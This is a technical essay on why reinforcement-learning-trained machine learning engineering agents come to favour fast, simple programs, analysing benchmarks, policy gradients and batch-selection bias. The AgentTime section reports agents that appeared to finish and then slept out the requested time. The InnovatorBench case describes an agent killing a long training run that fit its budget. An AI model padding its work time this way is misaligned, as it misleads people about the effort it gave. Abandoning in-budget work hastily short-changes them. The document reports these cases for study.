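# The bias toward fast, simple solutions in machine learning engineering agents trained by reinforcement learning

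## How an agent is trained to do machine learning engineering

Machine learning engineering means building a predictive model for a task, which involves preparing the data, choosing a type of model, training it, and checking how well it predicts cases it has not seen. A machine learning engineering agent (MLE agent) is a language model that does this work by writing and running code. Reinforcement learning can improve such an agent. In this method, the agent tries things, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to do what earned higher rewards. The main reward for an MLE agent is the held-out score, which is the score the model it builds gets on data not used to train that model.

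Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026, first circulated in 2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that agents trained by reinforcement learning come to favor programs that finish in seconds, even where slower ones score higher. Whether this is a defect, and what causes it, depends on details of the training that are easy to overlook.

### The task and its score

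Most tasks in this field come from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. The organisers publish one set of data with the answers and a second set without them. Entrants submit predictions for the second set, and a leaderboard ranks them by score. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) packages 75 of these competitions so that an agent can attempt them offline. Each comes with its description, its data, a grading program that runs locally, and a snapshot of the human leaderboard, which is used to set the thresholds for bronze, silver and gold medals. The agent submits a file of predictions, which counts as valid if the grader can score it, even if the predictions are poor. Agents built on GPT-4o made a valid submission in only about half of their attempts.

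MLE-bench is designed to test agents, while *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is also designed to train them. It has more than 200 competitions, 150 of them for training and 50 for evaluation. An agent can run code, read the error messages and try again, and its reward is the share of human competitors it outranks.

The running example is random-acts-of-pizza, an MLE-bench competition. People post requests for a free pizza on an online forum, and the task is to predict which requests succeed. The data include each request's title and text, along with facts about the requester, such as the age of their account and how often they have commented. The dataset is small; the original competition supplied 4,040 requests with known outcomes.

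The grader scores the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of successful requests whose predicted probability is above the cut-off against the same share for unsuccessful requests. The area under it is the chance that a random successful request has a higher predicted probability than a random unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

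The outcome of a pizza request is hard to predict, so scores fall close together. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the large models of 2024 reached final scores between about 0.62 and 0.65 with AIDE, software that repeatedly prompts a language model for better programs. A gap of 0.02 is therefore not trivial on this task.

### One training step

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with about three billion parameters, as the agent. A training step starts with a prompt. The prompt for the pizza task contains the location of the data files, a sample of the data, a list of available software packages, and instructions to write a plan of three to five sentences followed by one block of code. The instructions don't include a time limit or any mention of speed.

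The agent then writes its reply, which contains a plan and a program. In one example from the paper, the program converts the text of each request into numerical word weights, keeping at most 1,000 words, and trains a random forest on them (a model that averages the votes of many decision trees, here 100). It then writes a predicted probability for every test request into the submission file. The program has fewer than thirty lines and could not be much longer, because the whole reply, including the plan, is limited to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. This limit restricts how elaborate a program can be, regardless of its running time.

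Next, the program runs in an isolated environment. This run trains the random forest on pizza requests, and it is one step in the reinforcement learning that trains the language model that wrote the program. The program's execution time is the wall-clock time of this run, which does not include the time the agent took to write the program.

If the program produces a valid submission, the grader compares the predictions with the hidden answers and returns the AUC as the reward. (The score is negated for competitions in which lower is better.) A program that fails gets −10 plus a little partial credit for the steps it completed. Once 128 programs have finished, the algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters and the next step begins. The updated agent and a store of its earlier programs carry over, but the random forests do not. The programs are kept because half of the prompts require the agent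 to improve on an earlier solution instead of starting from scratch.

The held-out test answers stay hidden from the random forest, but they reach the agent indirectly through its scores. Yang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each competition and took the reward from the same grader that later produced the reported results, so an agent could in principle adapt to that test set. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead trained on 848 artificial tasks and tested on real competitions that the agent had not seen.

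### The policy gradient

The rule that turns scores into changes of the agent is a policy gradient. "Policy" is the standard word for the agent's tendencies, that is, how probable each possible reply is for a given prompt. The rule makes a reply more probable in proportion to how much better than expected it turned out. When the agent writes one program per prompt, the formula is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\;\hat{A}(s,a)\,\right]$$

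Here $s$ is the prompt, $a$ is the reply with its program, and $\theta$ is the agent's parameters. $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent gives this reply to this prompt, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the parameter change that would raise that probability fastest. $J$ is the expected reward, which training tries to maximise. $\hat{A}(s,a)$ is the advantage, which is the reward for this reply minus the expected reward for this prompt. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the replies that the current agent tends to write.

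Suppose the agent's pizza programs score 0.60 on average. A random forest that reaches 0.65 has an advantage of +0.05, and the update makes programs like it more likely. A program that reaches 0.55 has an advantage of −0.05 and becomes less likely.

There are two common ways to estimate the expected reward. Yang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward. Zhou and colleagues used a group-based method (GRPO), in which the agent produces several solutions to the same task. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

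The formula does not include running time. A program that scores 0.64 after one second has the same advantage as one that scores 0.64 after an hour, and both affect the agent's training equally. So if training does favour fast programs, the cause must lie outside the formula. It could be which programs are included in the average, what rewards they receive, or that fast programs score better.

### Why execution time matters here

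Language models learn mathematics by much the same rule, but execution time is not a concern there. The model writes an answer, a checker compares it with the correct one, and the reward is available immediately. In software engineering, the check is a set of unit tests (small programs that verify the code), which run in seconds. Yang and colleagues point out that the common training frameworks were developed around such problems and treat every action as if it took the same time.

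Machine learning engineering breaks that assumption, because checking a program means training a model. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 196 seconds per program on the MLE-bench competitions they started from. At that pace, an agent that runs one program at each of twenty turns takes over an hour to finish a single attempt, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), who also trained an MLE agent by reinforcement learning, give a range of minutes to hours for machine learning experiments. The spread matters more here than the average, because the agent's choices can make one program take a hundred times as long to run as another for the same task.

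### Waiting for slow programs, or not

In synchronous training, the algorithm collects a batch of programs and updates the agent only after all of them have finished. If 127 programs take ten seconds each and one takes ten minutes, 127 machines sit idle for more than nine minutes. Yang and colleagues reject this option as wasteful, since training a model for a hard problem can take days.

Asynchronous training removes the wait. Several copies of the agent, called actors, write and run programs at their own pace, while a separate process, the learner, updates the agent using the runs that have finished. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for tasks of uneven length, in which completed runs go into a queue, the learner assembles batches from it, and later runs use the updated agent. The algorithm in Yang and colleagues falls between the two schemes, because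 it starts more programs than a batch needs and updates the agent as soon as enough have finished to fill the batch.

A well-known drawback of asynchronous training is lag. By the time a program's score arrives, the agent may have changed, so the learner is learning from the output of a slightly older version. The policy gradient requires an average over the current agent's output, and Zhou and colleagues avoid asynchronous methods because of this mismatch. However, the evidence that a small lag does damage is thin. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run in which the samples trailed the agent by roughly 3.3 updates, and learning reached about the same level as in the comparison system. That run covered 30 iterations of one maze-solving task and involved no machine learning engineering, so it is weak evidence about programs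 that run for an hour.

When the learner stops waiting for every program to finish, this affects which samples it receives as well as how old they are (the lag). The make-up of each batch then depends on the order in which programs finish, and fast programs finish first. Yang and colleagues set out to correct this bias by weighting each program's contribution by its execution time.

### Three time limits

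Papers in this area speak of "the time limit" or "the time budget" and can mean quite different things.

| Limit | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One program | A single run of the agent's code | 9 hours in MLE-bench with AIDE; 90 seconds in the training by Zhou and colleagues |
| One attempt | All the writing, running and revising on one task | 24 hours in MLE-bench; 12 hours and 15 steps in MLE-Dojo |
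| Training compute | The reinforcement learning of the agent itself | 1 to 3 days on 8 A100 GPUs per task in Yang and colleagues |

The limit on one program stops a run that takes too long, usually before it gets a score. The limit on an attempt allows a slow program but leaves less time for others. Under MLE-bench's rules, for example, an agent can run an eight-hour program, but only three of them fit into its 24 hours. Training compute constrains the researchers and affects the agent only indirectly. Yang and colleagues trained until the reward levelled off. But training compute does explain why researchers set tight limits on single programs during training. Zhou and colleagues allowed 90 seconds, whereas in one of their later tests the same kind of agent had 24 GPU hours for each task.

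Chan and colleagues told their agents the time limits for the whole attempt and for any single run, but the agents showed little sign of budgeting their time. They rarely wrote about how long their code would take, and under two of the three scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools), they sometimes quit within minutes, despite having 24 hours. These were prompted models from 2024 with no reinforcement learning on these tasks, so a habit of stopping early can evidently exist before any such training begins.

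### Low ambition is not the same as speed

Low ambition means choosing a simple, reliable approach when the agent could carry out a harder one within its budget and get a better final model. A short execution time may be a sign of low ambition, but a fast program may also be the best one. A long execution time doesn't rule out low ambition either, since an agent can spend hours trying thousands of settings for a basic model without attempting anything difficult.

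*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) gives an example of a simpler program that ran faster and scored better, from a competition on matching horror stories to their authors. One agent combined two types of text feature and trained 1,200 boosted trees (decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it), reaching a log loss (lower is better) of 0.727 in 13 seconds. Another agent used word counts and logistic regression, a simple classifier, and reached 0.469 in 5 seconds. The researchers picked this one pair of programs as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often simpler programs score better. But Yang and colleagues report that, in their experience, high-scoring programs tend to be fast, and they expect execution times to fall somewhat during training for that reason alone.

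The other conditions in the definition also matter, because an agent is not unambitious for passing over an approach it cannot use. The pizza prompt prohibits downloading pretrained models, so the agent cannot fine-tune a large one. Other approaches are unavailable because a three-billion-parameter model cannot write them without errors, or because they need ten hours under a nine-hour limit.

Whether an agent prefers fast programs is a separate question from whether that preference makes it do worse at its assigned goal. A plot of execution times over the course of training helps answer the first question. To answer the second, someone has to find a slower program that the agent could have written, check that it fits the limits, and score it.

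## What the 2025 experiments observed

The main evidence that trained agents drift toward fast programs is one curve. Yang and colleagues plotted the average execution time of the programs their agent wrote for the pizza competition. It fell steeply during training, and the agent ended up with a program that takes less than a second. The same paper reports that training made the agent much better, good enough to beat far larger models on most tasks. This improvement makes it harder to tell how much the drift toward fast programs hurt the agent's performance.

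### A small trained model against large prompted ones

Yang and colleagues used 12 of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench, whose data included text, images and tables. They picked competitions for which the untrained Qwen2.5-3B could produce a valid submission within a batch of 128 tries, because reinforcement learning can't improve an agent that never succeeds. This rule probably favours competitions where a short, simple program gets a reasonable score, and leaves out many that need long training runs.

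Once the reward had levelled off, they drew 128 programs from the finished agent and recorded the best score. They did this three times per competition and averaged. The scores for comparison come from Chan and colleagues, who had run large models with AIDE, mostly for 24 hours per attempt. Six of the twelve competitions give an idea of the spread:

| Competition | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE | Qwen2.5-3B after training | Improvement |
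|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf species (log loss, lower is better) | 0.436 | 0.124 | 72% |
| Chatbot preferences (log loss, lower is better) | 2.211 | 1.081 | 51% |
| Pizza requests (AUC, higher is better) | 0.627 | 0.663 | 6% |
| Plant diseases (AUC, higher is better) | 0.990 | 0.970 | −2% |
| Essay grading (agreement with human graders, higher is better) | 0.794 | 0.746 | −6% |
| Patent phrases (correlation, higher is better) | 0.805 | 0.527 | −35% |

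Yang and colleagues report that the small model improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22% across all twelve tasks. The small model did better on eight tasks and Claude on three, and Claude made no valid submission on the remaining one. Against GPT-4o under three different scaffolds, the small model did better on nine tasks.

The 22% is an average of percentages from different scales, and some of them make the trained agent look better than it is. In the chatbot competition, programs predict which of two answers a user preferred, or whether they tied. A program that gave each of the three outcomes a probability of one third would get a log loss of about 1.099 (the natural logarithm of 3). The trained agent's 1.081 is barely better than that, and it counts as a 51% improvement only because Claude's average was so much worse.

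The gain on the pizza task depends on taking the best of many programs. The trained agent's best program scores about 0.66 with 64 or more samples, but only 0.621 with eight, slightly below Claude's result. AIDE also tries hundreds of programs on this task (317 on average in 24 hours), but it has to choose among them without seeing their test scores, whereas Yang and colleagues used the grader to pick the best of the 128.

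The experiments show that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a very small model's performance on a task it trains on. Because all the large models in the comparison date from 2024, the results don't indicate how such a model would compare with the large models of 2026.

### The fall in execution time

Yang and colleagues produced the execution-time curve by running a standard distributed training framework on the pizza task, without their proposed correction for execution time. Each point is an average over 128 programs. They labelled three kinds of program on the plot. A grid search, which trains a model for every combination of settings on a list and keeps the best, scored 0.52. A random forest scored 0.65. The agent settled on logistic regression, which scored 0.64 and which they call "fast but suboptimal".

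The 2025 version of the paper attributes the collapse to training on Kaggle challenges in general. The ICLR 2026 version refers to one text classification task, which is more accurate because the curve covers only the pizza competition. In the paper's second pair of execution-time curves, from the test of the proposed correction, average execution time fell even with the correction in place.

Ordinary learning should account for part of this fall, because better programs are often faster, and the labels on the plot fit that explanation. The grid search scored barely better than guessing and was probably the slowest of the three, because it trains so many models. An agent that drops it saves time and scores higher. Only the switch from the random forest to logistic regression lowered the score, by 0.01.

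### How much the faster program cost

The 0.01 difference between the two models is small compared with other variation in scores on this task. The trained agent's final result of 0.663 has a standard error of 0.011 across three runs. Asking the agent to revise an earlier program during training, instead of always starting from scratch, raised the result from 0.643 to 0.663, twice the difference between the models.

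The test set also adds uncertainty. With 1,000 test requests, 250 of them successful, a standard approximation puts the standard error of an AUC near 0.65 at about 0.02. Comparing two programs on the same requests is somewhat more precise because they share part of that error, but the difference between 0.65 and 0.64 is still too small to show that random forests are better at predicting which pizza requests succeed. The agent's reward, however, is the score on this particular test set, so the random forest did earn a slightly higher reward.

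In a stronger case from the paper's appendix, a trained agent wrote a pizza program that scored 0.66 and took 115 seconds. The program combines word weights from the request with nine facts about the requester, such as account age and number of comments. It then runs a grid search over 96 settings of a random forest, testing each three times, so it trains 288 forests before the final one. This shows that the agent could write a slower and better program within the token limit and without downloading anything.

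Even so, this result doesn't prove that the extra time raised the score. The facts about the requester may account for most of the gain. A logistic regression with the same inputs might reach 0.66 in about a second, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

The token limit and the pizza prompt's ban on downloads also narrowed the agent's choice of slow programs. In a second appendix example, from the essay-grading competition, the agent was further limited by the small model's failure to carry out its more ambitious plan. The plan was to load a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) from a software library that in fact specialises in image models. The code contains no transformer and instead trains 1,000 boosted trees on word weights, which takes 281 seconds and scores 0.73.

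A ban on downloads may also explain the large deficit on patent phrases. Competitors must predict how similar two short phrases are in meaning, and word counts work poorly when the phrases share no words. A pretrained language model is the obvious choice. If the prompt for that competition carried the same ban, even an agent with no preference for speed would have had trouble. For these reasons, the experiments can't show how much a bias toward speed would lower the scores of an agent that is able to fine-tune a large network for several hours.

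### What the average can hide

The curve has another weakness, which is that it averages over all programs, including those that crashed. A program that fails to load its data may stop within a second, while a working one goes on to train a model. If $p$ is the share of programs that make a valid submission, the average execution time is

$$\bar{t} = p\,t_{\text{valid}} + (1-p)\,t_{\text{failed}}$$

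where $t_{\text{valid}}$ and $t_{\text{failed}}$ are the average times of working and failing programs. Training raises $p$, often from a few percent to nearly everything. The average can therefore change a lot while the working programs stay exactly the same.

A Stanford student's course project, which was not peer reviewed, shows how large this effect can be. It repeated part of the pizza experiment using the group-based method GRPO instead of PPO. In a run meant to measure costs, with a small model called Phi, the share of valid submissions rose from 3.1% to 91.4%, and average execution time rose from 2.66 to 64.33 seconds. The increase in execution time is the opposite of the trend Yang and colleagues reported.

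Run times of 0.5 seconds for every failing program and 70 seconds for every working one would produce both of those averages. The student project doesn't report the two times separately, so this is only one possible explanation. But it shows that the average could have grown 24-fold because more programs worked, without the agent coming to prefer slower ones.

The original curve could understate or overstate how much faster the working programs became. If early failures were quick crashes, the growing share of valid programs should have pushed the average up. It fell anyway, so the working programs must have sped up by more than the plot suggests. But if some failures were programs that hung until a time limit stopped them, each one added the whole limit to the total, and an agent that learned to avoid them would bring the average down without giving up any useful method. Yang and colleagues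 mention that slow programs "might often time out", but they don't separate these cases in the curve.

The main run of the student project is closer to the original finding. It trained a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code, first on example solutions and then with 100 steps of reinforcement learning. At the start, 2 of 128 programs produced a valid submission, and at the end all 128 did. The agent had settled on word weights with logistic regression, which scored 0.629. Feeding some of its better earlier programs back into training raised the score only to 0.630.

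A different algorithm and a somewhat different model produced the same kind of program, so logistic regression is less likely to have been an accident of one training run. This doesn't show that speed was the reason, because the template is also short, common in example code and hard to get wrong. The preliminary training on examples may have favoured it too.

To measure the bias cleanly, researchers would first plot execution time for valid programs only and count crashes and time-outs separately. They would then compare the agent's program with the best known slower program that fits the token limit and the prompt's rules. The 115-second forest is a candidate for the pizza task. They would run both programs with several random seeds and score them on requests not used to train the agent. They would repeat this on competitions where the slower program wins by a wide margin, because a gap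 of 0.01 is too small to show whether a preference for fast programs lowers scores. Neither the work by Yang and colleagues nor the student project included such a test.

### ML-Agent

ML-Agent, which Liu and colleagues trained in 2025, is the other natural place to look for the same drift toward fast, simple solutions. They trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on nine tasks together. They saw slow execution mainly as an obstacle to collecting enough experience, and they dealt with it before reinforcement learning began.

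Liu and colleagues chose tasks that run quickly, mostly with small datasets. A prompted agent based on GPT-4o-mini made 10,000 attempts at these tasks, each limited to 15 steps and 30 minutes. ML-Agent first learned to imitate the recorded attempts. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly started from a situation saved partway through one of them, took a single action and received a reward. They describe this as practice on individual decision points. ML-Agent doesn't have to complete a whole attempt each time, but an edited program still has to run before it can be scored.

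The reward for a successful edit is the improvement it brings, as a share of the distance between the starting script and the best human result:

$$R = \frac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{init}}}$$

Here $m_t$ and $m_{t+1}$ are the scores before and after the edit, $m_{\text{init}}$ is the score of the starting script, and $m_{\text{best}}$ is the best human score. The reward is −1 for an error and 0 for running out of resources such as memory, because in that case the edit may have been legitimate.

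Liu and colleagues' system improved the starting scripts by an average of 16.4% on 13 competitions, ten of which it had not trained on, compared with 21.0% for GPT-5 with AIDE. They track this gain, the cost of each attempt and the variety of edits, but not how the execution time of the agent's programs changed during training. Their results therefore neither confirm nor rule out a drift toward faster solutions.

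The design would also make a drift toward fast, simple solutions hard to see. The tasks are quick, so the agent has little time to save, and it starts from a working script, so each action changes an existing program instead of choosing a new one. Liu and colleagues also deliberately exposed the agent to slower methods by seeding the recorded attempts with varied suggestions. Their examples for an image task include adding layers to the network and using higher-resolution images.

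One published attempt runs counter to the bias toward fast solutions. The competition task is to remove stains and creases from scanned documents, and the starting script trains a neural network for five passes over the data. ML-Agent raised this to ten, changed the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network's weights), and then lowered the learning rate, reasoning that smaller steps might help. The researchers selected this single attempt to illustrate the system, but it does show that an agent trained by reinforcement learning on quick tasks can still choose to train a model for longer.

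### Whether prompted agents are hasty too

The early quitting in MLE-bench suggests that agents can rush even without being trained on machine learning engineering, but the agents tested there ran on models from 2024. Extra time also didn't help those models much. GPT-4o with AIDE scored 0.645 on the pizza task in 24 hours and 0.638 in 100 hours.

*InnovatorBench* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2 on language model research tasks, several of which require training a model. In a case it labels "impatience", a training run needed about 10 hours and the agent had about 21 hours left. The agent noted that progress was slow and its time was limited, and proposed "a third, simpler approach that might train faster". It then killed the run, which hurt the result.

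This case closely fits the earlier definition of low ambition, because the harder approach was already running and was within the budget. But it is a single hand-picked failure, with no count of how often such failures happen. In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly waited while its models trained, and agents took more than 11 hours to reach their best results. All four models are from 2025, so the case is better evidence that the failure can occur than that it is common now.

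*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on current models. It gave agents 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, removed the usual time caps, and told them to work for a full stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task three times, with a different period each time. The study tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the company's Claude Code software, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex.

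Fable 5.1 stopped early on 89% of the requests for the longest work periods, typically after about 30% of the requested time, but overran on 79% of the requests for the shortest. It mostly worked until it considered the task done, regardless of the requested time, rather than showing a general preference for finishing fast. When the requested time for the same task grew 16-fold, Fable 5.1 worked 1.9 times as long, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.0 times and GPT-6 Astra 12.1 times.

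Machine learning engineering has no natural end point, because a score can nearly always go up. On open-ended tasks like this, Fable 5.1's results imply about 8.5 times as much work when it was asked to work 16 times as long, compared with about 1.6 times as much on the remaining tasks. It still stopped well short on one optimisation problem, where it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

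GPT-6 Astra came within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, so early stopping is evidently not a fixed trait of current agents. But session length is an imperfect measure of effort. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept until the time was up. An agent can also fill a long session with hundreds of quick programs, so these results are evidence of how soon agents stop, but only indirect evidence of which programs they prefer.

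An experiment on machine learning engineering itself gives some evidence against built-in haste. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro (Preview) under several total time budgets, with prompts that differed only in the stated limit and the reminders of time left. Results improved steadily with larger budgets. Agents with different budgets also performed differently after the same elapsed time, before any of them had run out of time. The paper interprets this as the agent adjusting how much it explores to the time it expects to have. The experiment scored the best submission so far with hindsight and tested only one model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. The prompt in the pizza experiment gave the agent no time budget, and this result suggests that such information can matter.

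These experiments don't establish why large prompted models favor fast solutions. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning before release, often on coding tasks, and rarely publish how they treated slow runs. A bias that looks inherited to the user may have come from that earlier training.

The pizza experiment is easier to interpret on this point because the same small model was measured before and after training. Its programs took longer on average at the start than at the end, so the model didn't have the sub-second habit before training. Logistic regression on word weights was one of the easiest programs it could already write, and training made that program dominant. The execution-time curve alone doesn't show whether this happened because the program was fast, because it seldom failed, or because it scored nearly as well as anything else the model could produce.

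## How slow runs lose influence during training

Yang and colleagues argue that execution time falls because fast programs return more results than slow ones in any given period and so account for more of the agent's training. But fast programs do not return more results when programs are run in the usual way. Slow programs can still lose influence in other ways, which have different observable effects.

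### The sample-frequency argument

Suppose the agent writes two kinds of program, $x$ and $y$. In a training period of $T$ seconds, according to Yang and colleagues, the algorithm collects approximately

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

samples of $x$, and the same expression with $y$ gives the samples of $y$. Here $\pi(x \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent writes $x$ when given the prompt $s$, and $\Delta t_x$ is the execution time of $x$.

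The next step adds up what these samples contribute to the policy gradient. If $\hat{A}_x$ is the average advantage of $x$, the total is

$$G_x = \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_x}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s)\,\hat{A}_x$$

Each program's contribution to the gradient is divided by its execution time, $\Delta t_x$, so a one-second program carries 100 times the weight of an equally probable 100-second program with the same advantage. To correct this, Yang and colleagues propose a duration-aware gradient, which multiplies each contribution by $\Delta t_x$ to cancel the division.

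The paper's appendix proves that this remedy points the update in the right direction. But the proof assumes the first step, that a program's frequency among the observed samples is proportional to its probability divided by its execution time. Tian and Yang also describe the earlier work as correcting a time bias in asynchronous updates, but they do not re-examine how the bias arises.

### What a busy worker returns

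The following check is a new calculation, not one from the paper. Consider a worker, meaning a process that has the agent write a program, runs it to the end, and then starts again with a new one. The average time per program is

$$\bar{t} = \pi(x \mid s)\,\Delta t_x + \pi(y \mid s)\,\Delta t_y$$

Over a long period the worker completes about $T/\bar{t}$ programs. A share $\pi(x \mid s)$ of them are of kind $x$, because that is how often the agent writes $x$. So

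$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\,T}{\bar{t}}$$

The denominator is now the same for both kinds of program. Slow programs lower the total number of results without lowering their own share.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to write a program that takes 1 second or one that takes 100 seconds. The average run takes 50.5 seconds, so in 10,100 seconds one worker completes about 200 programs, roughly 100 of each kind. The formula in the paper gives 5,050 fast programs and about 50 slow ones. It is wrong because it ignores that a worker can't return fast programs while it is busy with a slow one. Adding identical workers multiplies both counts by the same factor.

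The paper's formula instead fits a worker that divides its time equally between fast and slow programs, since running 5,050 fast programs takes 5,050 seconds and running about 50 slow ones takes the same time. This would happen if half of the machines ran only fast programs and the other half ran only slow ones. In general, the formula holds when the share of machine time spent on each kind of program equals the agent's probability of writing it. But those probabilities determine which program the agent writes next, not how long a machine spends running it.

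Training on several tasks at once can come close to this arrangement. If each task has its own fixed set of machines, the number of results it returns is inversely proportional to its programs' running time. Yang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each competition, so this doesn't justify the formula in their case.

### A larger share of the gradient is not yet a preference

The argument has a second gap. Even if fast programs are over-represented, seeing a below-average program more often only makes the agent drop it sooner.

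Whether over-representation favors speed depends largely on how many programs fail. For example, a batch of 100 programs might contain 50 that crash and receive −10, 40 that are fast and score 0.64, and 10 that are slow and score 0.65. The average reward is about −4.7, so both kinds of working program have an advantage of about 5.3, and the difference of 0.01 between them hardly matters. The fast programs together get about four times the reinforcement of the slow ones because there are four times as many.

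Now suppose that no program crashes and the batch has 80 fast programs and 20 slow ones. The average is 0.642. The fast programs have an advantage of −0.002 and the slow ones +0.008, so the update moves the agent toward the slow programs, despite the lopsided batch. (These figures use the batch average as the expected reward. PPO's second network learns its predictions from the same batches, so it should behave similarly once it has caught up.)

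Over-representation of fast programs is most harmful early in training, when failures are common and any working program looks excellent by comparison. The problem should correct itself later, as long as the learner still receives some slow programs.

### Keeping the first programs to finish

The algorithm that Yang and colleagues publish collects a fixed number of results per round, although their formula describes collecting results for a fixed period. In each round, the algorithm starts $m \cdot B$ programs, where $B$ is the batch size and $m$ is a multiplier greater than one, and learns from the first $B$ to finish.

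This rule selects for speed. With a batch size of 128 and a multiplier of 2, 256 programs start together. If 40% are fast, about 102 fast programs finish first, leaving 26 places in the batch for the 154 slow ones. Slow programs then make up 60% of what the agent wrote but only 20% of what it learns from. If half of the 256 programs are fast, they fill the whole batch and the agent learns from none of the slow ones.

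In general, if a share $f$ of the programs is fast, slow programs make up a share $1 - mf$ of the batch, or zero when that number is negative:

| Fast programs written | Slow programs written | Slow in batch, $m = 1.25$ | Slow in batch, $m = 2$ | Slow in batch, $m = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

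These numbers depend on the order in which programs finish, not on the time between them. A two-second program loses its place to one-second programs just as surely as an hour-long program does. In the paper's formula, the bias instead grows with the ratio of the running times.

The table also applies only when all the programs start at once. If a single machine runs them one at a time from a queue, the first 128 to finish are the first 128 in the queue, regardless of speed. Real systems fall between these two cases, depending on how many programs they can run in parallel. Yang and colleagues report the batch size but neither the multiplier nor the number of parallel machines, so readers can't calculate from the paper how strong the selection was in the experiments.

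Once the batch contains no slow programs, the self-correction described above stops. Training then compares fast programs only with one another. Nothing in the batch shows that a slow program would have scored higher, so the agent can keep producing fast ones indefinitely. It can still improve, but only by finding better fast programs.

Selection can also distort the measurement of execution time. In the example with 1-second and 100-second programs, raising the fast share from 40% to 50% lowers the average running time of the programs the agent writes from 60 to 50 seconds, but it lowers the average in the batch the learner keeps from 21 seconds to 1. A plot of kept programs would show a steep fall even though the agent's behavior had changed only a little. The published curve may well show kept programs, because each point is an average over 128 programs, which is also the batch size. If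 so, the curve may exaggerate the fall, though some of the fall must be real because the agent did end up writing logistic regressions that run in under a second.

There is some evidence that selection wasn't extreme at the start of training. Programs that crash also tend to finish early. With a multiplier of 2, if more than half of the programs crashed within a second, they would fill the batch and exclude almost every working program. The untrained model fails often, so the learner would rarely receive a held-out score. Partial credit for completed steps could still allow the model to improve. But Yang and colleagues also trained without partial credit, and this usually succeeded, although it was slower and one run on plant diseases never produced a valid submission. If those runs used the same collection rule, then the multiplier was small, there were few machines, or many failures took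 about as long as a quick working program.

### Results that arrive late

A training system can also keep unfinished programs running and use their results in a later update. Slow programs then still influence training, but they miss the early updates.

If 128 workers start together, again with equal odds of a 1-second and a 100-second program, each completes on average one fast program before it draws its first slow one. About 128 fast results therefore arrive within roughly the first ten seconds, enough to fill a batch with no slow programs. Then almost nothing arrives until the 100th second. About 96 of the next 128 results are slow. If the agent never changed, the counts would even out over time. But the agent has already learned from the first batch before the slow results arrive, and it may now write fewer slow programs.

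*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same pattern in a large language model. The model generates text asynchronously during training, and short texts finish first and dominate the first training batches. The remedies include discarding some of the short samples that return early, until the mix of lengths reaches its steady state. Another is a cap on how many samples from each dataset the system generates at once, which controls each dataset's share of the batch. This account fits the busy-worker calculation, in which the bias is mainly present at the start and fades as slow results start to arrive.

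Slow programs are at a further disadvantage because the agent has changed by the time their results arrive. If the agent updates every 30 seconds, a ten-minute program returns its result 20 updates after the agent wrote it. PPO adjusts for these changes by multiplying a sample's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the agent wrote it (for language models, token by token). Suppose updates based only on fast programs have cut the probability of a good slow program to a tenth. Its high score then counts for roughly a tenth of what it would have counted for when the program was written. This adjustment is statistically sound, since the aim is to improve the current agent, but it means the early batches affect how much the agent can still learn from the slow program.

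While the agent is abandoning slow programs, late results come from an earlier version of it that wrote more of them. A batch can therefore contain more slow programs than the current agent would produce. This partly offsets the effect of arriving late, so late arrival is a milder problem than being left out.

Systems differ in how much lateness they accept. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that designers of asynchronous systems assume nearly up-to-date samples are good enough for stable learning. A result that is 20 updates old fits that assumption poorly. *Part II* (2025), which introduces a training system called ROLL Flash, sets a freshness limit for each sample. A designer can enforce such a limit by making training wait for old samples or by discarding them. With an update every 30 seconds, discarding everything more than four updates old would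 exclude any program that runs for much over two minutes, even if no one had set a time limit. DeepSeek's developers limit the share of outdated samples partly by controlling when training waits, which is safer for slow runs than discarding samples.

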